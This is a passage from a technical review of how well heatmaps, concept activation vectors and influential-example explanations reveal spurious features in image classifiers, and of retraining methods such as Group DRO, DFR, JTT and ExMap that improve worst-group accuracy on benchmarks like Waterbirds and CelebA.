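When the tag was in the image, all four methods located it fairly well in faulty models. They did much worse on the blur, scoring 0.13 to 0.35. However, an appendix table gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison on the bone-age images, so the blur result is uncertain.

The false alarms are a bigger problem for an engineer. Heatmaps also highlighted the tag for models that did not use it. For dog breeds, the gradient map of a model that did not use the tag resembled the ideal map of the tag more closely (0.76) than the gradient map of a model that did (0.71). A bright tag on such a map is therefore almost no evidence that the model relies on it. Clark and colleagues also found that watermarks receive attribution whether or not a model uses them.

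### Do heatmaps of ordinary images contain a warning?

An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps then show no sign of the fault, but their results support this poorly. When the tag was the planted feature, the heatmaps of faulty and sound models differed considerably for three of the four methods. Their similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak or just above weak on the researchers' own scale. Only guided backpropagation produced heatmaps that looked much alike, with a similarity of 0.64 to 0.75. This may be because methods of this type hardly depend on a network's later layers, as earlier research had found.

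Two sound networks with different random starts may also produce quite different maps, so a low similarity doesn't mean that the tag caused the difference. If the similarity between sound networks were also about 0.37, the faulty models' maps would contain no visible warning, whereas at 0.8 they would contain a strong one. The results tables don't compare sound networks with each other, so we can't tell from them which is the case.

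*Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence for medical imaging* shows how useful it is to have a baseline from models trained without the bias. The researchers planted a bias in brain images and measured how strongly each model's heatmaps highlighted the affected region. The biased models' heatmaps highlighted it more than the baseline models' did. After two of the repairs they tried, the differences in performance between groups almost vanished and the highlighting returned to the baseline level. However, this comparison relied on the researchers already knowing which region to measure.

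Even a real difference in explanations may not help an engineer who has only one model and no sound version to compare it with. And even if the engineer noticed an unusual pattern over the bones of a hand, it would not suggest that the model was relying on a hospital tag.

### Information that people can't see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the human observer with a classifier. For each planted feature, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models and computed explanations for the models' predictions. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to predict whether an explanation came from a faulty or a sound model. Its accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models is the Explainer Divergence Score. A score of 50% means the classifier did no better than guessing.

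The images were computer-generated shapes from dSprites and 3dshapes, and the planted feature was a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image. Integrated gradients produced the heatmaps.

| Dataset and feature | Heatmaps | Influential training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
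| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

On 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even on heatmaps of images that lacked the planted feature and came from classes unconnected with it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these heatmaps that would alert a person. On dSprites, the classifier was only 59% to 69% accurate on heatmaps of such images.

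They also tested the similarity measure on artificial heatmaps. In the ideal set, maps for faulty models highlighted the stripe and maps for sound models highlighted the shape, but the CCM similarity between the two kinds of map was still 0.991. Maps of pure noise scored 0.996, whereas Adebayo and colleagues had measured less than 0.00023 for two random images. The values evidently depend on how researchers prepare and scale the maps, so a threshold from one study can't be used in another.

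The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because a faulty model's heatmaps can differ systematically from a sound model's without showing a person what is wrong. The classifier also learned from 70 models with the fault it had to detect, an advantage no engineer has. Its success shows that the heatmaps contain information about the fault, but someone who could build 70 faulty models with the right planted feature would already know what to suspect.

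### Concept activation vectors

Concept activation vectors, from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), let an engineer test whether a network relies on a suspected concept, such as a hospital tag in X-rays. The engineer collects images that show the concept and others that don't, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets using the network's activations in one layer. The classifier's weights form the concept vector $v$, which points in the direction that separates activations for images with the tag from those without it.

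Let $f_l(x)$ be the activations of layer $l$ for image $x$, and let $h_k$ be the function that turns them into the score for class $k$. The sensitivity of class $k$ to the concept is

$$S_k(x) = \nabla h_k\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v.$$

A concept's sensitivity measures how fast the class score rises as the activations move a little in the direction of the concept, $v$. Suppose a layer has two units and $v$ = (0.6, 0.8). An X-ray with gradient (2, 1) has a sensitivity of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, and one with gradient (−3, 1) has a sensitivity of −1.0. The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the share of the class's images with a positive sensitivity. If 90 of 100 pre-puberty X-rays have a positive sensitivity, the score is 0.9. The score ignores the size of the sensitivities, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every image can score 1.

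A concept does not have to correspond to a particular region of the image. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses the example of testing whether the concept "woman" affects a prediction of "doctor". The result depends heavily on the example images used to define the concept. If the pictures for "water" also contain ducks, the concept vector will point partly towards ducks, and a sound bird classifier will seem to rely on water. Pictures of lakes and forests without birds would make a better pair of sets.

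Adebayo and colleagues used 325 images per concept and trained the linear classifier 100 times to guard against chance results. The concept scores revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. They also produced fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When the researchers tested only ordinary concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, they found no significant difference between faulty and sound models. This doesn't prove that the scores were the same, but an engineer who saw only these results would have no basis for suspecting a fault.

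One method finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments and treating the segments as candidate concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

The third kind of explanation ranks training images by their influence, meaning how much the loss on a test image would change if that training image were given more weight. When the model was faulty, more of the top-ranked training images for a test X-ray with the tag also had the tag than when the model was good. But more of them also came from the test image's own class, which an engineer could mistake for a sign of a good model.

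### The study of 200 participants

Adebayo and colleagues then showed 200 people the predictions of dog-breed classifiers, with or without explanations. About half had trained a model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only a randomly chosen group about possible spurious features. The table gives the median ratings.

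| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who saw concept scores and knew what to look for rejected the faulty model, giving it a median rating of 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the other explanations were ineffective in practice.

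The ratings also support a milder reading, that heatmaps made people more doubtful about the faulty model without leading them to reject it. With heatmaps, the median rating for the faulty model was one point below that for the sound model, whether or not participants had been told. The gap was the same with concept scores. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, counts the study among those that found a benefit. But a median of 3 would hardly stop a hospital from using a classifier.

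### Other user studies

Müller reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps. Of the 47 that compared giving people heatmaps with giving them no explanation, 55% found a benefit in at least one condition, 70% found no effect in at least one, and 30% found harm in at least one. Heatmaps helped most consistently when the task was to detect a bias in the model. They did not help people understand why a model confused two similar classes, such as two species of fox.

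Some of the harms matter for finding spurious features. In one study, AI developers stopped looking for more faults once a few examples had convinced them they had found one. In another, heatmaps were better at helping people see that a model relied on an artefact than that it did not. Few of the 68 studies tested the people who would do this work. At least 62% used laypeople, and 6% used AI experts.

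In experiments in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), participants who received uninformative explanations were worse at predicting a model's output than those who received none. Participants saw five images with the model's predictions and then had to predict its output for seven new ones.

Research with clinicians is less encouraging about heatmaps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies. Explanations raised trust or confidence in 24 of the 33 studies that measured either. But only six studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including wrong predictions, and two of those found an improvement. In one of the better studies, AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant.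 Methods that show similar cases or counterfactual images had more consistent benefits, though fewer studies have tested them.

In a randomised study, 457 US clinicians diagnosed patients with breathing failure using chest X-rays and other records. They were 73.0% accurate without AI. Predictions from deliberately biased models lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points if they also saw heatmaps, and the difference between these two figures was not significant. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the clinicians were misled even though the explanations openly highlighted irrelevant evidence, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

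Warning people about AI errors may help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (April 2026), participants classified images of fictitious tissue samples with help from a biased AI, and they adopted less of its bias when warned about its errors.

People also read more into an explanation than it contains. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) studied this with tabular data about applicants. Some participants took the size and sign of a feature's contribution as evidence of how to change that feature, and assumed that a pattern for one applicant would hold for others. An engineer makes the same mistakes by seeing a lake highlighted in one image and concluding that removing it would change the prediction, or that the classifier treats every lake the same way.

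### Explanations can be worse for some subgroups

Some explanation methods fit a simple model that imitates the classifier. Its fidelity is the share of cases in which the two agree. Average fidelity can hide a failure on a minority subgroup, just as average accuracy can.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how the fidelity of explanations differs between groups in four tabular datasets about income, law students, intensive care and reoffending. The largest gap was in LIME explanations of a neural network that predicted which law students would pass the bar exam. Their fidelity was 21.4 points lower for one racial group than on average. In other cases the gap was close to zero. The group with the worst explanations was not always the smallest. Simpler explanations with fewer features often had larger gaps, and rebalancing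 the data used to fit the explanations did not reliably remove the gaps.

These results are for tabular data, and heatmaps don't have a fidelity score of this kind. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback to surgeons* gives a hint of the same problem in video. It examined a system that rates surgical skill. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of the system's explanations for needle handling was 0.54 for operations on smaller prostates and 0.47 for larger ones. An engineer who wants to know why a classifier fails on waterbirds on land should therefore test an explanation on that subgroup, even if it works well on the rest of the data.

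### Changing the suspected feature

A more direct check is to add, remove or replace the suspected feature, keep the rest of the image the same, and count how many predictions change in each subgroup. Adding a feature works well for tags and marks, as in the spurious score or the watermarks of ImageNet-W. It is better to replace a background, because every photograph must have one.

Any edit can change a classifier's output, so the engineer also needs a control edit that changes the same area in a similar way but keeps the suspected feature. For a bird on land, the test edit could paste the bird onto a lake, and the control edit could paste it onto a different land scene. Both edits use the same outline, so they replace the same number of pixels.

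The table shows invented results for 200 images in each Waterbirds subgroup. The two middle columns count the images whose prediction changed to the class that usually appears on the new type of background. For landbirds on land, for example, both count changes from "landbird" to "waterbird".

| Subgroup | Other type of background | Same type (control) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 62 (31%) | 8 (4%) | 27 points |
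| Landbirds on water | 84 (42%) | 12 (6%) | 36 points |
| Waterbirds on land | 45 (22.5%) | 9 (4.5%) | 18 points |
| Waterbirds on water | 50 (25%) | 10 (5%) | 20 points |

Because each image gets both edits, the comparison is paired. Let $b$ be the number of images that change only after the test edit, $c$ the number that change only after the control edit, and $n$ the number of images. The difference and its standard error are

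$$d = \frac{b - c}{n}, \qquad SE = \frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n}.$$

Suppose four of the landbirds on land change after both edits. Then $b$ = 58 and $c$ = 4, so the difference is 27 points with a standard error of 3.4. The 95% interval runs from about 20 to 34 points, so the classifier clearly uses the type of background.

To test whether the background explains the failures, the engineer can replace it and count how many errors are corrected. Suppose the classifier labelled 100 of the 200 landbirds on water as waterbirds. Replacing the background with a land scene corrected 84 of these errors, while replacing it with another water scene corrected 12. The type of background therefore accounts for about 72 of the 100 errors, the difference between the two. Sixteen birds were still labelled as waterbirds on land, so the engineer should look for another cause of those errors, such as blurred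 pictures, wrong labels or species that resemble ducks.

### When edits mislead

An unfamiliar edit can change predictions for reasons unrelated to the suspected feature. Suppose an engineer covers a hospital tag with a black rectangle and 40% of the predictions change. If a black rectangle of the same size in another corner changes 38%, the tag accounts for only about two percentage points. The empty backgrounds in the *ExMap* experiment have the same problem.

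A second control is to test the same edit on a model known to be sound. Adebayo and colleagues' sound models had spurious scores below 0.1, so adding a tag did not by itself push images into one class. Engineers rarely have a sound model for their task, but they may be able to train one on a small dataset where the feature is balanced across the classes.

Pasting leaves sharp outlines. These are harmless in Waterbirds, where every training image is a composite, but could confuse a classifier trained on ordinary photographs. An image generator makes smoother edits, but it may also redraw the bird's feet or change the light on its feathers. Copying the original bird's pixels back into the edited picture keeps the feet unchanged, and someone who doesn't know the classifier's predictions should check a sample for changes in lighting. Tiny changes to many pixels can also flip a prediction without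 altering anything a person could name, so a flip alone doesn't identify the cause.

Some features can't be changed alone. Making a face in CelebA look more masculine may also shorten the hair or add a beard. If the classifier's prediction changes, the engineer can conclude only that it responds to the combination of these changes.

A single edit can also have too little effect. In UrbanCars, one helpful cue usually offset a misleading one. The engineer should therefore test suspected features together as well as separately.

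An intervention can test only a cause that someone has thought of. *Mask of Truth* similarly criticizes methods for detecting bias in medical images because they often cover a single type of bias and depend on prior knowledge of it.

### A procedure for testing a suspected cause

1. Write down the suspected feature, the subgroup it harms and the direction in which predictions should change. Decide on the smallest effect that would matter, such as 5% of predictions.
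2. Take fresh images from every subgroup, leaving out the ones that raised the suspicion.
3. Make a test edit and a control edit of equal size for each image. Have someone confirm that the true class is still recognisable and that nothing else has changed.
4. Run the classifier on all three versions. Record the predicted class and the class scores, because a score can move a long way without changing the prediction.
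5. For each subgroup, calculate the difference between the test and control edits with its 95% interval, and the share of the original errors that only the test edit corrects.
6. Repeat the test with other suspected features changed at the same time.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Predictions change in the expected direction far more often than with the control, and most of the subgroup's errors disappear | Confirms the suspected cause |
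| Predictions change far more often than with the control, but most of the errors remain | The classifier uses the feature, but something else causes most of the failures |
| The whole interval lies below the smallest effect that matters, both alone and in combination with other features | Refutes the suspected cause for this kind of edit |
| The interval includes both zero and effects that matter | Undecided, and more images are needed |
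| Both edits change many predictions, or the changes go to unrelated classes | The edit is disruptive and needs a better design |

An explanation is difficult to refute when the subgroup is small. If none of the 133 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds validation set changed, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 2.3% (3/133). A validation set with the training proportions would contain only about 14 such images, and if none of those changed, the true rate could be as high as about 20%.

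## Retraining for subgroup robustness

Once an engineer has confirmed that a spurious feature causes a subgroup's errors, they can retrain the classifier to give minority subgroups more weight. The methods differ mainly in the subgroup labels they require. Group DRO needs a label for every training image, deep feature reweighting needs labels for a small separate set, and Just Train Twice uses labels only to choose its settings. ExMap and several newer methods infer the labels.

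### With subgroup labels for every training image

The simplest repair is to balance the data, either by discarding images until all subgroups are equally large or by sampling equally often from each. Discarding worked for CelebA, whose smallest subgroup has 1,387 training images, but it fails when the smallest subgroup is tiny. In UrbanCars, only 10 of the 4,000 training images in each class have both an unusual background and an unusual object, so discarding images to balance all eight subgroups leaves 80. When Li and colleagues did this, accuracy weighted by each subgroup's share of the training data fell from 97.6% to 71.1%.

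Group DRO (DRO stands for distributionally robust optimisation) keeps all the images and minimises the average loss of the worst subgroup:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $n_g$ for the number of training images in subgroup $g$ and $\ell$ for the loss on one image. An earlier algorithm trained on whichever subgroup was currently worst, which Sagawa and colleagues found could be unstable. They instead give each subgroup a weight $q_g$ and change it gradually. If $\ell_g$ is the subgroup's current loss and $\eta$ the step size, the new weight is

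$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta \ell_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta \ell_h}}.$$

Suppose the four Waterbirds subgroups start with equal weights and $\eta$ is 1, which is much larger than in practice. The last column assumes the losses stay the same for a second step.

| Subgroup | Loss | $e^{\text{loss}}$ | Starting weight | After one step | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
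| Landbirds on water | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

The algorithm then multiplies each image's gradient by its subgroup's weight before updating the network. With these losses, waterbirds on land would contribute about 10% of the total loss in standard training, but 69% after one step of Group DRO.

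Group DRO weights subgroups by their loss rather than their size, which helps when the smallest subgroup isn't the hardest. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with sampling equally from each subgroup. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 91.4% with Group DRO and 88.0% with equal sampling, and on CelebA it was 88.9% and 83.3%. These gaps are at most about twice their standard error, so equal sampling is a reasonable first attempt.

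Group DRO works poorly if the network can fit every training image, because the loss is then close to zero in all subgroups and gives almost no basis for weighting one subgroup more than another. A strong penalty on large network weights or stopping training early prevents this. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

| Settings | Waterbirds, standard training | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, standard training | CelebA, Group DRO |
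|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

The same restrictions make standard training worse for minority subgroups. A network that can't fit every training image fails first on the rare ones, because they add little to the average loss.

Small subgroups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy, so Sagawa and colleagues add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each subgroup's loss. When $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. With the strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

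### With a small labelled set

Labelling every training image is expensive, but a hospital may be able to label a thousand. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* presents deep feature reweighting (DFR), which uses such a set to refit only the last layer of a network after standard training. The method assumes that the network has learned to recognise both the bird and the background, but that its last layer gives the background too much weight. In the earlier two-feature model, refitting on balanced data would set the background's weight to zero, which helps the minority but lowers accuracy on the majority.

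The supplement to *ExMap* gives the procedure in detail:

1. Discard labelled images at random until every subgroup is as small as the smallest. For the Waterbirds validation set, this leaves 133 images per subgroup, or 532 in total.
2. Run these images through the frozen network and normalise their embeddings.
3. Fit a logistic regression to the embeddings, with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero. To choose the penalty's strength, fit on half the images and measure worst-group accuracy on the other half, using five different splits.
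4. Repeat the fit with 20 different random selections of images and average the resulting weights.

Refitting the last layer of a large ImageNet model takes only minutes on one graphics processor.

The labelled images should be ones the network has not trained on. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) refitted the last layer of the same network on balanced training images and on balanced validation images. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 73.8% with training images and 92.5% with validation images. On CelebA, it was 87.6% and 89.4%. They attribute the large gap on Waterbirds to the training set having only 56 waterbirds on land. But validation images also gave higher accuracy on CelebA, even though its validation set has far fewer blond men than its training set (182 compared with 1,387). A likely reason is that the network has already fitted its training images, so their embeddings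 separate the classes more cleanly than those of new images.

DFR also assumes that standard training learns the core features well and independently of the spurious ones, as *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) explains. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out that a network can discard important attributes before the last layer. They improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by refitting on selected features from all layers.

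### With labels only for choosing settings

Just Train Twice (JTT) doesn't use subgroup labels in training. As Garg and colleagues describe it, JTT stops training a first network early, collects the training images it misclassifies, and trains a second network with extra weight on those images.

This works if the first network relies mostly on the spurious feature. Let $\rho$ be the share of images whose background matches the bird, and $\varepsilon$ the share of predictions that do not follow the background. Garg and colleagues show that the minority's share of the errors is

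$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho + (1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, minority images make up 72% of the first network's errors. Out of 1,000 images, it would misclassify 49 of the 50 minority images and 19 of the 950 majority images. Counting each of these errors 20 times when training the second network would raise the minority's share of the total weight from 5% to 43%. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, however, minority images would make up only 17% of the errors.

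JTT uses worst-group accuracy on validation images with subgroup labels to decide when to stop training the first network and how much weight to give its errors. *ExMap* lists JTT's worst-group accuracy with these labels as 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. Without the labels, JTT got 62.5% and 40.6%, no better than standard training.

### Inferring subgroups from heatmaps

ExMap, published in 2024, infers the missing labels by clustering heatmaps:

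1. Train a classifier in the standard way.
2. Make an LRP heatmap of the classifier's prediction for each validation image, and shrink it.
3. Cluster the heatmaps from all classes together, using the spectral clustering described earlier.
4. Combine each image's cluster with its class. Two clusters and two classes give four inferred subgroups, such as "landbird, cluster 2".
5. Use these inferred labels in DFR or JTT in place of real ones.

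The closest earlier method, GEORGE, clusters the network's embeddings instead. *ExMap* argues that embeddings also contain information that doesn't affect the prediction, whereas heatmaps show only what does. The table gives the worst-group accuracies that *ExMap* reported in 2024.

| Method | Subgroup labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 76.8% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% |
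| DFR | Validation | 92.1% | 86.9% |
| Embedding clusters (GEORGE) with Group DRO | None | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| Embedding clusters (GEORGE) with DFR | None | 91.7% | 83.3% |
| Heatmap clusters (ExMap) with DFR | None | 92.5% | 84.4% |

Clustering heatmaps instead of embeddings added only about one point. The retraining method mattered far more. On CelebA, the embedding clusters gave 83.3% with DFR but 53.7% with Group DRO.

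The Waterbirds result is also weaker evidence than it seems. Because the validation set has an even split of backgrounds, refitting the last layer on it would reduce reliance on the background even if the clusters were random. *Change is Hard* reports 89.0% on Waterbirds for a version of DFR that had no subgroup labels and balanced only the classes. CelebA is a better test, because blond men are as rare in its validation set as in its training set. The class-balanced version got 73.7% on CelebA, well below ExMap's 84.4%, although the two papers' set-ups differ.

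*ExMap* also ran the test without backgrounds, described earlier, on the repaired classifiers:

| Method | Average accuracy, original images | Bird only | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 98.1% | 44.2% | 53.9 points |
| DFR | 94.6% | 64.7% | 29.9 |
| Embedding clusters with DFR | 96.5% | 73.2% | 23.3 |
| Heatmap clusters with DFR | 96.0% | 78.5% | 17.5 |

The smaller drop suggests that the repaired classifier relies less on the background. But an accuracy of 78.5% is barely better than always answering "landbird", so it is little evidence that the classifier recognises birds well without a background.

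With JTT, ExMap's inferred labels worked about as well as real validation labels on Waterbirds (86.9% compared with 86.7%). Replacing spectral clustering with k-means, a simpler algorithm, made almost no difference. ExMap did worse on pictures in which people or other birds distract from the main bird.

### Newer ways to infer subgroups

After a first round of training, Garg and colleagues (June 2026) split each class into an "easy" branch of correctly classified images and a "hard" branch of misclassified ones. Their method then trains a separate output for each branch and can repeat the split. Without subgroup labels, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds, below ExMap, and 86.1% on CelebA, slightly above ExMap.

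The finished classifier also assigns each new image to a branch, so an engineer can see which images it handles as exceptions. On Waterbirds, 82.2% of the landbirds on water went to the hard landbird branch, and 92.3% of the landbirds on land went to the easy one. Most images in a hard branch can still come from the majority group. At the training proportions, 82.2% of the landbirds on water would be 151 images, while the 7.7% of landbirds on land outside the easy branch would be 269.

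ProME, from August 2026, scores each training image by how much closer its embedding is to the average embedding of its own class than to that of the other class. It splits the images at the median score and trains the network to have a similar loss on both halves. It then refits the last layer on validation images with subgroup labels, as in DFR. Worst-group accuracy was 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA, compared with 92.9% and 88.3% for DFR alone in the same table.

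Most of the gain in worst-group accuracy seems to come from the refitting. Wang and colleagues compared four variants of the first stage on Waterbirds, including one that didn't try to equalise the losses. Their worst-group accuracies ranged from 69.0% to 81.2% before refitting and from 90.3% to 91.6% afterwards. An engineer who can label a validation set may therefore gain little from inferring subgroups in the training set as well.

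The same table includes XRM, an older method that trains two networks on separate halves of the data and looks for each network's confident mistakes on the other half. Combined with Group DRO, XRM reached 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA without subgroup labels. Its CelebA result is better than those of both ExMap and the branching method.

### A benchmark of 20 algorithms

Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models to compare 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of photographs, text, clinical notes and chest X-rays. For each algorithm, they tried 16 random combinations of settings and reran the best one three times. Their main results assume that users have no subgroup labels, so methods such as Group DRO have to treat each class as a single subgroup.

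The algorithms consistently improved worst-group accuracy on datasets where the main problem was a spurious correlation or class imbalance. They helped little with attribute imbalance and did not help with attribute values missing from the training data. To find out why, Yang and colleagues balanced the data separately for the last layer and for the rest of the network. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, compared with standard training.

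| Part trained on balanced data | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Attribute generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |
| Rest of the network | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

This supports DFR's assumption for spurious correlations, where the network already has useful features. For attribute imbalance, the features themselves seem to need improvement.

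DFR had the highest average worst-group accuracy across the 12 datasets, 66.2% compared with 59.9% for standard training. The whole gain came from four datasets: Waterbirds (+19.9 points), CelebA (+16.1), and the chest X-ray datasets CheXpert (+34.1) and CXRMultisite (+10.7). On the other eight, DFR was 0.6 points worse on average. The four datasets that improved all have class imbalance, so part of the gain may come from correcting the class proportions.

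Yang and colleagues also looked for a way to choose among versions of a model without subgroup labels. Choosing the version with the best accuracy on its worst class gave worst-group accuracy an average of 1.8 points below the best possible choice, compared with 15.0 points below when choosing by overall accuracy. Worst-class accuracy is easy to compute because validation images normally have class labels.

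Worst-class accuracy can't replace a check of the subgroups, however. The Waterbirds network of You and colleagues gets only 35.7% of landbirds on water right, but its worst-class accuracy would be 93.9% if it were tested at the training proportions. The loss from choosing by worst-class accuracy was also largest on CelebA (5.0 points), which has a strong spurious correlation.

Higher worst-group accuracy also came with lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of the images assigned to a class that really belong to it. Suppose 133 of 1,000 people are blond, and a classifier finds 80% of them while mislabelling 2% of the others. It labels 106 people correctly as blond and 17 wrongly, so its precision is 86%. If retraining raises the share found to 92% but the share mislabelled to 8%, precision falls to 64%. In a hospital, a similar change could mean many more false alarms, so someone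 has to decide whether finding the extra cases justifies them.

### Repairing one feature can strengthen another

Li and colleagues used UrbanCars, which has two spurious features, to test what happens when an engineer has labels for only one of them. The table shows how far accuracy falls, in percentage points, when one or both features are unusual for the car.

| Method | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
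|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, both features labelled | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO, only background labelled | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, only object labelled | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| JTT, first network stopped after one pass | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT, first network stopped after two passes | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |

For a fair comparison, Li and colleagues also used the background labels to choose the settings for standard training. Compared with standard training, Group DRO cut the accuracy drop for an unusual background from 14.6 to 4.2 points but increased the drop for an unusual object from 11.3 to 26.9. Labelling only the background gives four subgroups, such as urban cars on country backgrounds, and in each one the object matches the car in 95% of images. A network that switches from relying on the background to relying on the object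 therefore does well in all four, so worst-group accuracy over these subgroups doesn't reveal the switch.

JTT has the same problem, even though it uses no group labels in training. As noted earlier, a network relies mostly on the background after one pass through the data and more on the object after two. The point at which the first network stops training therefore determines which feature the second network learns to avoid and which it uses more.

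In the ExMap paper's UrbanCars experiments, ExMap reduced all three accuracy drops. It reduced the drop when both features were unusual from 69.0 to 30.7 points, while DFR with labels for both features reduced it to 14.2. Clustering embeddings instead reduced it only to 63.4 points and slightly increased the drop for an unusual object.

Li and colleagues propose Last Layer Ensemble, a method for engineers who know which features to suspect but have no labels for them. It makes altered copies of the training images, for example with swapped backgrounds, and trains a separate last layer for each kind of alteration. Another classifier estimates which kind of alteration a new image most resembles and weights the layers' outputs accordingly. On UrbanCars, the three drops were 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. The method can't protect against features that nobody thought to alter.

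### Choosing the subgroups to train on

The subgroups that reveal a problem may be the wrong ones to use to fix it. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray classifier that was more accurate for one sex than the other. Balancing the data by sex did not help. Later research found that men and women differed in how often their X-rays showed chest drains and ECG wires, which the classifier used as signs of disease. When researchers balanced the test data for these objects, the classifier was equally accurate for both sexes.

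Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four datasets, three of images and one of text. In one, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, the spurious feature was a pacemaker, and the second attribute was the patient's sex. The spurious feature matched the class in 95% of examples from one group (such as one sex) and 80% from the other. The table shows accuracy for these two groups after training with different subgroups, averaged over Group DRO and balanced sampling.

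| Subgroups used in training | Accuracy in the worse group | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Second attribute, such as sex | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| Class and second attribute | 69.9% | 7.4 |
| Class and spurious feature | 77.9% | 3.2 |
| Class, spurious feature and second attribute | 79.2% | 2.0 |

Training on the two groups that showed the gap did not narrow it. The slight worsening in this table is within the variation between runs, but grouping by the second attribute lowered overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments across four retraining methods. The presence or absence of a pacemaker still matches the diagnosis in at least 80% of the images, no matter how the two sexes are weighted. Weighting by both diagnosis and pacemaker can reduce this to 50%, at which point the pacemaker no longer helps predict the diagnosis.

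Retraining with the right subgroups can help even if some of their labels are wrong. Alloula and colleagues deliberately mislabelled up to half of the labels. Performance fell once more than 10% were wrong, but Group DRO and balanced sampling still beat standard training. Retraining with completely random subgroups generally did worse than no repair. The tolerance for labelling errors is encouraging for methods that infer subgroups, although a clustering algorithm's mistakes are less random and may concentrate in one kind of image.

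An engineer who finds an accuracy gap between men and women should therefore test what the classifier relies on before retraining it. If edited X-rays confirm that it uses chest drains, the engineer should label each X-ray by whether it shows a drain. After retraining, the engineer should still measure accuracy by sex to check that the gap has closed.

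## Removing a spurious feature with the help of explanations

Once an explanation has revealed a spurious feature, an engineer can target that feature directly instead of reweighting subgroups. The main options are to penalise the classifier for using the feature, remove it from the network's activations, or generate training images in which it no longer correlates with the class. A 2026 comparison found that these methods usually work better than reweighting when images are scarce, but one of its authors developed the method that performed best.

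### Penalising attributions in forbidden regions

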